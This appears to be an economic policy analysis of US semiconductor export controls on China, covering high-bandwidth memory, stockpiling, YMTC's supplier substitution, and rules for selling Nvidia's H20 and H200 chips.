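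The new rules gave Chinese HBM developers a protected market but also made their work harder. They covered machines for making and packaging HBM and put more than 140 Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*. One of the companies was Wuhan Xinxin, a YMTC subsidiary that was developing HBM. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* says the rules aimed to cut off as much of its foreign equipment as possible. But Washington left CXMT, the leading Chinese HBM developer, off the list, and Patel expected CXMT to keep buying more from Applied Materials.

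No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own HBM but does not say who makes it. By October, CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. In tests, its memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

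This is a mixed result compared with earlier expectations. China missed Allen's date for large-scale HBM2 production by at least 11 months. But Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* described CXMT as three to four years behind the leaders, with plans for HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027. If CXMT begins limited production of HBM3E around the end of 2026, it will be slightly ahead of that plan, though with a weak product.

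Also, only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT must therefore make 3.3 to 5 chips for every one it can sell, while SK Hynix makes about 1.4. If foreign HBM were freely on sale, few customers would pay enough to cover that waste. But Reuters reports that Chinese firms buying restricted memory through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price, and it expects CXMT's version to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

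This is the kind of market described in the infant-industry reply. The controls have made a crude product worth buying, and CXMT can use the orders to improve it. But CXMT was already well established by the second quarter of 2026, when it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier, with 10% of revenue. It also began developing HBM while Korean firms were still selling to China, so the December 2024 rule did not start the work.

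Washington could have restricted HBM in October 2022, when it restricted AI chips. That would probably have slowed Huawei's production, because Huawei would have had to find other memory for its chips two years earlier. But it might not have slowed CXMT's research. CXMT would still have had its experience with ordinary memory and many of its American machines, and Chinese chip designers would have needed a local supplier two years sooner. An early ban on a finished product does little to stop a domestic firm from gaining expertise if the firm can gain the same expertise by making related products.

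### Early controls and difficult technologies

Chinese firms have made the most progress in AI chips, where they had products before the controls, and the least in EUV lithography, where they had none. HBM lies in between. This pattern fits the argument for early control, but it would also have appeared if timing made no difference and AI chips were simply the easiest of the three to develop and EUV lithography the hardest.

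The effect of early controls is hard to separate from the effect of a technology's difficulty, because difficult technologies also tend to be easier to control early. EUV lithography machines are so hard to build that only ASML had mastered them, so China had no maker of its own and the United States needed the agreement of just one government. Allen cites an analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, which found that the complexity of a technology and its market predicted China's progress towards self-sufficiency better than export controls did. By that measure, a Chinese EUV machine would probably have been many years away even if ASML had been free to sell to China.

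The EUV controls have also been in force the longest, at seven years, compared with four for AI chips and two for HBM. Chinese EUV developers have therefore had the most time to respond, yet they are furthest from a usable product. The extra time did not make up for the difficulty of building the machine, but this comparison can't show how much of that difficulty came from the controls. A fair test would compare two equally difficult technologies that the United States controlled at different stages of their development in China. DUV and EUV lithography come closest, but DUV is much easier to develop.

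Successful early controls are also easier to remember than unnecessary ones. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk praised the October 2022 rules as prescient because they came before ChatGPT's release made the importance of AI chips obvious. Officials who act early must choose technologies before they know which will matter, and some of their choices will cost exporters sales without denying China anything important. We can't estimate how often that would happen from three technologies that turned out to matter.

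It is too late to act early on most of the products that Washington was debating in December 2026. Chinese firms already sell etching tools, deposition tools and AI chips, and have started to produce immersion DUV machines. EUV optics are an exception, because Chinese researchers have struggled for years to match Zeiss's mirrors. Stopping the trade in scrapped machines and secondhand parts, which are among the few foreign examples they can still learn from, would hinder them without taking any established product off the Chinese market.

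## Does it help if firms can predict the next control?

Firms order machines and start research based on what they expect, so a control can change their behaviour before officials write it. Firms may know when a particular rule will start, how Washington chooses which products to restrict, or that Washington has promised no further restrictions. Each kind of knowledge affects stockpiling and research differently.

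Advance notice of a particular rule mainly leads to stockpiling. The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory gave exporters about a month to comply, which is enough time to build up inventory but far too little for research. In the discussion that Welch and Schneider published the day after the rule came out, Schneider predicted that planes full of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Dylan Patel defended the delay, arguing that an immediate ban would have left sellers with older memory that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted.

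A stable rule for what to restrict, such as a fixed waiting period for every new chip, lets firms predict years ahead which products will be restricted. Buyers then have little reason to hoard products that the rule leaves on sale. But the rule also makes research into the restricted products less financially risky, because a Chinese developer no longer has to worry that the foreign seller will return to the market.

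A promise not to widen the controls reduces both stockpiling and research if firms believe it. Firms that doubt it will keep preparing for wider controls.

### How likely must a ban be?

In the earlier invented example, a Chinese firm needs about 27% of a $10 billion market to cover the cost of developing an AI chip. It can expect 5% under open trade and 60% under a full ban. If it thinks a lasting ban has probability q, its expected share is 5% + q × 55%, so it can expect to cover its cost if q is above about 39%.

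| Chance of a lasting ban | Expected share | Expected profit before research cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $0.075 billion | Stays out |
| 25% | 19% | $0.28 billion | Stays out |
| 50% | 32.5% | $0.49 billion | Invests |
| 100% | 60% | $0.9 billion | Invests |

In the third row, the firm starts its research while every foreign chip is still on sale, so Washington has created a competitor without denying China any chips.

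A smaller chance of a ban is enough to justify continuing research than starting it. If a firm has already paid half its research costs, the remaining $0.2 billion a year is worth spending when the chance of a ban exceeds about 15%. A promise that would have kept the firm from starting may therefore be too weak to make it stop.

Doubts about how long a ban will last have the opposite effect. Suppose the chip will sell for five years and the firm is sure that a ban is coming, but expects Washington to lift it after two years. The firm's average share over the five years is 27%, so it barely covers its costs. If it expects the ban to last only one year, it doesn't enter the market. Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 may have discouraged some Chinese chip designers, though they also gave customers more reason to distrust American supply.

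Buyers can respond to a much lower risk of a cut-off. Suppose a fab would lose $2 billion if its American suppliers cut it off, but could halve that loss by spending $100 million now on testing Chinese machines. The tests are worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 10%. They also let Chinese toolmakers find faults on a production line, and may lead to orders later.

### YMTC's Plan B

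In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace its American suppliers. Allen's study for CSIS attributes the campaign to fear of future controls, though YMTC had also seen what Washington did to ZTE and Huawei. More than 800 people worked on it for two years, according to Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*.

The company traced the origin of everything in its production lines, from chemicals and machines down to screws and bearings. It scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, with American parts scoring highest, and sent engineers to Chinese toolmakers' factories to verify the origins they had reported for their parts. After Wuhan's lockdown ended in April 2020, hundreds of engineers, many of them from little-known Chinese toolmakers, worked three shifts a day on the company's campus to replace as many foreign tools as possible. Managers raised the target for Chinese machines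 almost every month. They wanted at least a "Plan B" production line that Washington could not stop.

In September 2020 YMTC was still getting over 80% of its equipment from the United States and Japan, its vice president for supply chains, Zheng Jiuli, said in The Star's *China's top memory chipmaker can't wean itself off US for now* (2020). Chinese firms had made progress in etching, cleaning and coating, but Zheng said there were too few local alternatives to replace everything. YMTC's audit found no quick substitute for high-end lenses, precision bearings, good vacuum chambers or radio-frequency parts. The company kept building production lines with American equipment and hired more compliance lawyers to avoid giving Washington an excuse to restrict it.

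After the country-wide controls of October 2022, Lam Research, the American maker of etching and deposition tools, suspended the supply of equipment and services to Chinese customers. Che reports in *Tech war* that YMTC stepped up work with Chinese toolmakers, including a major Beijing company, on replacements for crucial parts of its Lam machines. By 2026 Chinese suppliers had provided more than half the equipment for YMTC's third fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. The company still depended on imported lithography machines.

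Fear of a control was enough to start the search for substitutes, but most of the replacement seems to have come after the control. The effects of the two can't be fully separated, because the earlier tests presumably made the later purchases easier. The Chinese government was also involved from the start. YMTC's executives reported to economic officials every month, and the national chip fund owned 24% of the company. A private company without such supervision might have assigned fewer people to the search.

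Other chipmakers also became more willing to try Chinese machines. An executive at Kingstone, which makes machines that implant charged atoms in silicon, told Nikkei Asia that customers had booked all its capacity for 2021. A manager at another chipmaker said nobody would previously have bothered with local machines that might harm production quality. Washington had already put SMIC on the Entity List by then, so not all of these customers were acting only because they feared future controls, but the country-wide controls were still more than a year away.

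### Buying ahead

American officials have said since 2022 that they would update the chip controls every year, and they issued large updates in October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese buyers therefore knew roughly when the next restriction would come but not what it would cover, so the obvious response was to buy early and in large quantities.

Patel estimates that China's share of the big toolmakers' sales rose from about 30% to the high 40s after October 2022, with a peak of 49% for some companies. Allen estimates that China bought three to five years' worth of equipment. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese fabs were struggling to "digest" the machines they had already bought.

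Companies hoarded chips and parts as well. Huawei stockpiled several years' supply of American chips before the US government closed the loopholes that let it buy them. In 2021 YMTC, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers opened a shared warehouse for parts whose supply they thought was at risk. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, partly blamed Chinese panic buying for that year's worldwide chip shortage.

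In December 2024 Allen expected Chinese equipment purchases to fall within a year or two, because fabs had already bought what they would need later. Patel thought purchases would continue, because strategic buying can last longer than the market would justify. Both seem to have been partly right, since ASML still sees strong Chinese demand but expects China's share of its 2026 sales to be far below the peak Patel describes. That share is an imperfect test, because it also falls when sales to other countries grow.

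A stockpile postpones both the shortage that a control is meant to cause and the demand for domestic substitutes. A fab with foreign machines in storage can keep expanding and has less reason to order Chinese ones. In the invented example, a stock of foreign chips that lasted for three of the five years would cut the Chinese firm's average share to 27%, the same share as under a two-year ban.

A toolmaker can foresee roughly when its customers' stockpiles will run out. If it needs four years to develop a machine and the fabs have stockpiled four years' worth, it can start now and finish about when they need it. The stockpile then covers the fabs during the period when the control could have hurt them most. This works only if the toolmaker can pay for its research in the meantime, which state money makes much easier.

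Some stockpiled products stay useful longer than others. An AI chip in a warehouse falls further behind with each new generation, while an etching machine can be useful for many years if the fab can get spare parts. Tom's Hardware reports that stockpiled foreign tools are keeping YMTC's first two fabs running. Washington could still reduce the value of such a stockpile by later banning parts and servicing, which would offset some of what China gained by buying early.

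Washington could also impose controls without notice. Allen complains that officials update the controls only once a year while Chinese customers and their suppliers constantly look for loopholes. A sudden ban would leave buyers less time to stockpile the product it covers. But surprise is most useful to a government that doesn't expect to need it again, because buyers would learn that any other product could be cut off without warning, and would stockpile more of everything and test more Chinese substitutes.

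### A model of disruption risk

In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) modelled how the risk of a break in trade affects foundries, the companies that make other firms' chips. In the model, companies must decide where to build fabs before they know whether trade will continue. A fab can supply customers anywhere unless trade stops, in which case each market can buy only from fabs on its own territory.

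The companies also decide how much research to do on the next generation of chips. Research effort d succeeds with probability d/(1 + d) and costs c × d. If success raises the value of the company by G, the best effort is

d = √(βG/c) − 1

where β discounts the future gain because it arrives later. When βG is smaller than c, the company does no research. A company behind the leader has a lower c, because it can learn from what the leader has done. Using foundries' record of advances from 2010 to 2023, Miao estimated that followers pay only about 22% of the leader's cost for the same effort.

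Miao then examined the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Its "guardrails" restrict subsidised companies from expanding in China. To represent these restrictions, Miao barred TSMC and Samsung from building fabs in mainland China and compared the results for SMIC, which starts two generations behind.

With a 20% risk of disruption, the guardrails raised SMIC's gain from moving from 7 to 5 nanometres by 113%. SMIC's effort depends on this gain divided by the cost of its research, so the restrictions would have to make that research more than 2.13 times as expensive to reduce its effort. If disruption were certain, SMIC would have the whole Chinese market to itself, and the restrictions would have to make its research at least three times as expensive to stop its progress.

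The risk of a trade disruption had much less effect on its own. Without the guardrails, SMIC had little reason to innovate, since TSMC and Samsung could protect themselves by building fabs in China. With the guardrails but a low risk, SMIC's gain doubled from a small base, and its technology still advanced little. In the model, fear of a disruption led to substantial research only when foreign companies had no other way to serve Chinese customers.

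Miao also calculated how much the United States should subsidise its own fabs. When trade is secure, the best subsidy is small, because American taxpayers pay for the extra capacity while customers everywhere benefit from lower prices. As disruption becomes more likely, more of the benefit stays in the United States. The best subsidy rises from 16.7% of investment at a 20% risk of disruption to 25%, the CHIPS Act rate, at a 35% risk. The calculation covers only the United States, but the same logic would give Beijing a reason to increase its subsidies when American supply looks less reliable. Unpredictable controls could therefore induce state-funded research even if no company changed its forecast.

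In an extension of the model, Miao found that a small risk of a permanent break had effects similar in size to those of a larger risk of temporary disruption. A promise that only postpones a cut-off may therefore do little to discourage research if companies still expect a permanent one.

These results show how the incentives interact but are a poor guide to the size of the effects. Miao took the 20% risk from an index of geopolitical tension. The disruptions in the model stop all trade in chips, whereas American controls stop only some of it. The model also leaves out equipment controls, which hold SMIC back in practice.

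### Could Washington bind itself?

Some critics of the controls want Washington to restore trust by making its rules stable. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls for a "clear and sustainable policy" and says officials punished companies for following the rules. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss when Washington restricted the H20. In ITIF's view, such changes push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

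Washington could reassure Nvidia more easily than Nvidia's customers. For instance, it could promise to compensate a company whose product it banned even though the product met the published limits. Nvidia would then have less to fear from a change of policy, and officials would have a financial reason to avoid one. But a ban would still cut off a Chinese data centre's supply of chips, and fear of losing that supply leads data centres to order from Huawei.

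American export law does little to help officials make promises about future controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which applied its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates as well. In November 2025 it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau filed it on 5 November, four days before the earlier suspension ran out. It could act that late because the law exempts export rules from requirements for public comment and a delay, which also means officials can end a suspension as quickly as they can grant one.

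The Chinese affiliates have known since then that the restrictions may arrive in January. Two months is long enough to bring orders forward but much too short to plan a research programme.

The suspension is part of a wider trade truce, which the two governments extended by only two months when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), they left technology restrictions for the next round of talks. Beijing extended the suspension of its own measures for the same two months. In *China extends pause on US tariffs*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) says that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. That would be hard to do during the current negotiations, because threatening a restriction helps in bargaining only while the other side believes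 it might be imposed.

Congress could make a commitment that officials could not cancel on their own. But the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act would require officials to restrict exports, and neither guarantees that other exports will continue. Under the MATCH Act's annual review, Chinese fabs would know a new list was coming every year, much as they have since 2022, and would have the same reason to buy early.

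A binding promise would also weaken American security. If Washington had committed itself before the growth of inference made the H20 more useful, it would have had to keep allowing sales of the chip. Any sensible promise would therefore need an exception for changes in technology, and Chinese firms would have to guess how often officials would use it.

A narrower promise should be easier to believe. CSIS notes that since at least 2002, American policy has been to restrict advanced chipmaking machines and allow older ones. A promise to keep allowing sales of machines for legacy chips would have matched that practice, and officials would have had little reason to break it. Such a promise would be harder to believe today, because members of Congress have proposed banning immersion DUV machines throughout China.

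### Would Chinese firms still listen?

Allen thinks that no assurance would now change China's goals, and that American officials should put less effort into trying to change them and more into making them expensive to reach.

*A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* gives a more flexible account, in which countries reshape their economies to protect themselves from a dominant power, giving up some of the gains from trade in return for security. A government making this trade-off would spend less on protection if it thought the danger had fallen. Allen would presumably reply that Chinese leaders consider the danger so great, and value independence so much, that no likely American promise would lead them to spend less.

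Even if he is right about Beijing, individual companies may decide differently. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that YMTC would definitely keep buying from American suppliers if it could, although he also considered China's move to local suppliers irreversible. A fab benefits from better machines immediately, while the benefit of a Chinese substitute depends on how likely the fab is to need one. An assurance in 2021 might therefore have affected how many Chinese machines YMTC bought, even if YMTC would have tested them anyway.

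Chinese chipmakers now have less choice about where they buy equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that, under an unwritten rule, Chinese authorities typically refuse to approve a new fab unless at least half of its equipment is Chinese. A chipmaker would have to meet this quota even if it fully trusted Washington. Officials treat half as a minimum and eventually want fabs with no foreign equipment.

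An assurance could still affect purchases above the quota and purchases for advanced production lines, where Beijing grants exemptions if no Chinese machine exists. Lithography is the main example. YMTC plans two more fabs after its third, and because it could lose access to imported DUV machines, it has a reason to help Chinese lithography firms test their own. If it could count on ASML's machines and spare parts, it would have less reason to tolerate an unreliable Chinese scanner on its production line, whatever Beijing's long-term plans.

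## Can selling older chips keep a rival dependent?

If Nvidia is allowed to sell China a chip that is two generations old but still outperforms Huawei's best, some Chinese companies will buy it, and Huawei will lose revenue that would have helped pay for its next design. Huawei will also lose the help of those companies' engineers, who would otherwise have reported faults in its chips and written software for them. Khan and Flynn used part of this argument in 2020, when they advised Washington to allow chip sales to China but withhold the machines that make chips.

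Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the best-known version of this argument in July 2025, the day after Nvidia said it would resume selling the H20. According to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025), he wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. The United States would keep its three best chips and sell roughly its fourth best, which would still be one step ahead of anything China could build.

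### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, a software platform that runs on Nvidia's chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* describes CUDA as the industry standard, with a large stock of ready-made code and support for the main tools researchers use to build models. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN. A company that switches between them has to rewrite and retest its code, and its engineers have to learn a new system.

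Switching to domestic chips can go badly. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips at Beijing's insistence and failed because of persistent technical problems. Some of those problems may have come from the chips themselves, so the episode doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from changing software.

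Economists call this kind of advantage a network effect: the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, by Hashimzade and Sun (2026), models competition between a home firm and a foreign firm that both have one. The price that buyers will pay for the home firm's product is

p = a + r − (1 − b) × q − m × q*

where a is basic demand, r is the improvement from research, q is the home firm's sales and q* is the foreign firm's. The strength of the network effect is b, and m measures how closely the two products substitute for each other. Without a network effect, selling 10 more units lowers the price by 10. If b is 0.6, it lowers the price by only 4, because the new users make the product more valuable to everyone else. A firm that loses customers therefore also loses part of what its remaining customers would have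 paid.

Foreign sales hurt the home firm only by displacing domestic chips, and m is the number displaced per foreign chip sold. If m is close to 1, each foreign chip replaces about one domestic chip, but if m is close to zero, Nvidia could sell many chips without doing Huawei much harm.

It's unclear how long software can keep customers from switching. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND treats leaving CUDA as a one-time effort. Google made that effort when it moved to chips of its own design. Huawei is also reportedly writing software that would let programs made for CUDA run on its Ascend chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. It did the same with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android until it launched a version in 2024 that no longer needed Android.

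ITIF points out that developers who have switched may not want to switch back. This is a reason to sell chips before developers leave, but it also means that each year of restrictions makes resuming sales later less effective. When Lutnick spoke, Chinese companies had already had almost three years under the controls to start learning CANN.

### Three ways to set the limit

A government that wants to allow sales of older chips has to decide how good they may be. A fixed threshold, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze in place", keeps the performance limit constant. A sliding scale raises the limit as the best American chip improves, so China can always buy chips a set distance behind it. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, proposed a rolling threshold tied to China's best chip instead. American firms could sell only chips marginally better than the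 best one China could make at a commercially relevant scale.

The chips covered by these rules differ widely in computing power. According to Heim, the H100 has about 7 times as much as the H20, and the newer B100 has about 14 times as much. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but better memory. According to Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the H200 is about 30% more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 910C has about 5.4 times the computing power of the H20.

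Suppose the fixed threshold is just above the H20, the sliding scale allows half the power of the best American chip, and the rolling threshold allows 10% more than China's best. The 10% is invented, because Moolenaar gave no percentage. Suppose also that by late 2027 the power of the best American chip has doubled to 28, another invented figure, and Huawei has matched the H200, as it expects to.

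| Rule | Limit in 2025 | Best listed chip allowed | Limit in late 2027 | Best listed chip allowed | Limit as a multiple of China's best chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 | H20 | 1 | H20 | 0.2, then 0.1 |
| Sliding scale | 7 | H200 | 14 | B100 | 1.3, then 2.0 |
| Rolling threshold | 5.9 | H20 | 7.7 | H200 | 1.1, then 1.1 |

The fixed threshold gives Huawei more of the market each year, because the chips Nvidia is allowed to sell stay the same while Huawei's improve. By late 2027 it has almost the same effect as a full ban. The sliding scale keeps Nvidia competitive as long as American chips keep improving, but it gives Chinese AI developers much more computing power. In this example, they can eventually buy chips twice as good as any made in China. The rolling threshold keeps Nvidia slightly ahead of Huawei and relies on CUDA to turn that small advantage into sales.

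The H20 has less than a fifth of the 910C's computing power, but it moves data to and from its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with the 910C's 3.2. Memory speed matters a great deal for running finished models, so Chinese companies had good reasons to buy the H20 under a fixed threshold. Moolenaar's rule would measure processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. If a chip could be no more than 10% above the 910C on any of these, the H20's memory would be too fast and Nvidia couldn't sell it. With a 25% margin, the H20 would pass.

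Much of what Nvidia could sell would therefore depend on how officials defined "marginal". Officials would also have to agree on which chip is China's best. Huawei had made many of its Ascend chips with processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and a chip made entirely in China would probably be worse. In December 2025 Chris McGuire noted that Huawei's plans showed its 2026 chips performing worse than its existing best, so a limit tied to Chinese chips could fall as well as rise.

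### What each rule rewards

Rhodium Group argues that relaxing controls as Chinese chips improve gives China another reason to improve them, because every advance also forces Washington to allow better American chips. In the example, when Huawei progresses from 5.4 to 7, the rolling threshold rises from 5.9 to 7.7, and every Chinese AI company can then buy an H200.

Rhodium uses "sliding scale" to mean any policy that loosens as Huawei catches up, so its objection applies most directly to Moolenaar's rule. A scale tied to the best American chip would allow the same sales whether or not Huawei made progress.

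Under a rolling threshold, a better Ascend chip would let Nvidia sell a better competing chip in China, so Huawei would gain less from its research than under a fixed threshold. This would discourage the research if Huawei cared only about profit. But Beijing would gain from both the better Chinese chip and the better imports, and could pay Huawei to continue.

Moolenaar's proposal also gives Nvidia a reason to exaggerate how good Huawei's chips are. He wanted officials to rely on an annual assessment by American intelligence agencies, which would reduce that problem, but the assessment would still be uncertain. For 2025, the US government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more when they included processors Huawei had obtained from TSMC.

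### A cap on total computing power

Enough weaker chips can do the work of better ones, so Moolenaar also proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The total would include Chinese-made chips as well as imports.

His letter says American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025. If all chips were equally good and the cap applied to each year's additions, China could add 1.4 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 would leave 1.2 million imports, six times Huawei's output. If Huawei made 700,000 Ascend chips, the higher estimate, China could import only 700,000. The cap would let in many chips either way, but the number would depend heavily on officials' estimate of Huawei's output.

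It would depend even more on how they counted the chips already in use. Phillips-Robins puts the American lead in installed AI computing at more than ten to one, so China would be just under the cap. ITIF says China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity and the United States has 44%. By that count, China already has 57% of the American total, and Washington would have to refuse every sale. The two figures differ partly because data centres are used for much besides AI.

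Under the cap, each additional Ascend chip China made would reduce its permitted imports by a similar amount. Making more chips would therefore make China more independent, but would not give it more computing power until it could exceed 10% on its own. This partly offsets the reward that the rolling threshold gives China for progress.

The policy Washington adopted in January 2026 was much looser. It limited H200 sales to China to half the number sold to American customers, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an article for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. It also required an independent laboratory to check the chips. Officials would review each application separately, so they could still approve far fewer chips than the limit allowed.

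### Would imports displace Chinese chips or add to them?

All of these rules assume that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia buys less from Huawei. Critics of the H200 decision say this is wrong while Chinese fabs can't meet demand, because Huawei would still sell every chip it could make. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s would at least triple the AI computing power China could add in 2026.

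Estimates of China's chip supply and demand support McGuire's point. A consultant quoted in *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a December 2025 article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, estimated that China's cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips. Huawei was shipping 500,000 to 1 million a year, and no other Chinese company had shipped more than 100,000. Nvidia could have sold 3 million H200s and still left enough demand for Huawei to sell every chip it made.

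The consultant added that Huawei sold mostly to government-backed projects, while Nvidia sold mostly to cloud companies. None of those cloud companies treated Chinese chips as its main choice. In Hashimzade and Sun's terms, m was low. The consultant thought that H200 imports would have little effect on Chinese chipmakers in the short term but might increase reliance on Nvidia's software in the long term.

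Phillips-Robins expects Beijing to make companies keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign chips fill the remaining gap. He is less alarmed than McGuire because he thinks the number of chips matters more than the model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without restrictions China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year, which could cut the American lead in installed computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. A few hundred thousand would have much less effect. Many of those chips would replace other American chips that Chinese companies would have smuggled in or rented abroad, so they would add little computing power and take few customers from Huawei.

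ITIF repeats its argument that sales in China fund American research and take business from Chinese firms. It also says that China had surplus computing capacity after a surge of data-centre construction, and that access to electricity limits AI more than access to chips does. It thinks Huawei is less far behind than comparisons of single chips suggest. Huawei links 384 Ascend 910C processors into one system to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips.

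If China had more computing power than it needed, H200 imports would probably displace Chinese chips, as ITIF wants. But ITIF also reports strong Chinese demand for the H200, which is hard to explain if capacity was plentiful. The surplus and the demand could both be real if the idle capacity was in older or badly planned data centres, while companies training large models still lacked suitable chips. A Chinese cloud company's representative told the magazine Caixin that domestic chips could already handle some inference, but that computing power for training was in short supply overall.

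By November 2026 there was clearly a shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that some customers faced waits of over a year for the latest chips. Imports at that point would mostly have added to China's computing power. That could change as Chinese fabs grow, because once supply catches up with demand, each imported chip is more likely to replace one that Huawei would have sold. Bernstein expected no meaningful increase in Chinese production of AI chips until about 2027.

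Heim offers another reason to doubt that imports would hold Huawei back. SMIC uses its most advanced production lines largely for phone chips, so it has customers for better manufacturing even without orders for AI chips. Huawei's AI processors would then improve along with its phones. But he accepts that CANN, Huawei's AI software platform, would be worse if fewer developers used it. Selling older chips may therefore do more to slow Huawei's software than its hardware.

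### The H20 and the H200

The US government has twice tried letting companies sell older chips to China. Nvidia began selling the H20 there in early 2024, and Chinese companies were buying it in large numbers when the government restricted it in April 2025. The Trump administration reversed the restriction in July and then asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue.

Beijing's response was discouraging. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. State television repeated the accusation and criticised the chip's energy efficiency. Chinese guidelines called for 0.5 teraflops (a unit of computing speed) per watt, but the H20 delivered 0.37. In September, according to ITIF, the government banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's products.

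Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, suggested three explanations on the ChinaTalk podcast, all of which could be partly true. Chinese security agencies may have been worried by American proposals to track exported chips. Officials close to Huawei may have wanted to protect its sales. Or Beijing may have been pressing Nvidia to obtain further concessions from Washington, such as the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needed. Heim said that in Beijing's place he would have asked for the memory before the H20, because the memory would help China make better chips itself.

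In December 2025 President Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, and case-by-case licensing began the next month. Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 chips, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies did not immediately place orders. The State Department slowed the licences by asking for tighter conditions.

By July 2026 Washington had approved around ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that shipments were still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs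 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

In early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, half the number it had authorised at the start of the year. Beijing wanted companies to use them for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference.

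This choice deprived China of a lot of computing power. The H200 is about 30% more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the chips in Hong Kong had as much computing power as 780,000 of the Huawei chips. Chinese companies clearly wanted them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

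On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the previous quarter. Faisal described that revenue as coming from less advanced products, but the Hopper generation includes the H200. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong can't have been part of those sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only about $4,000 per chip.

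Too few H200s reached Chinese customers to show much about whether selling older chips would reduce Huawei's research. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits, may provide a better test. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If Beijing lets them in, Nvidia will have sold far more chips under a fixed threshold than it did through special licences.

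### How much of the market does Nvidia still have?

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market range from 95% to zero. Most are compatible because they refer to different dates or measure different things.

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated its share at 55% for 2025. In December 2025, an analyst told Caixin that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales in China had fallen to zero under the ban. The zero figure applies only to the end of the year, because Nvidia had sold H20s for months before then.

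*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, which was 34% of shipments and 44% fewer chips than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

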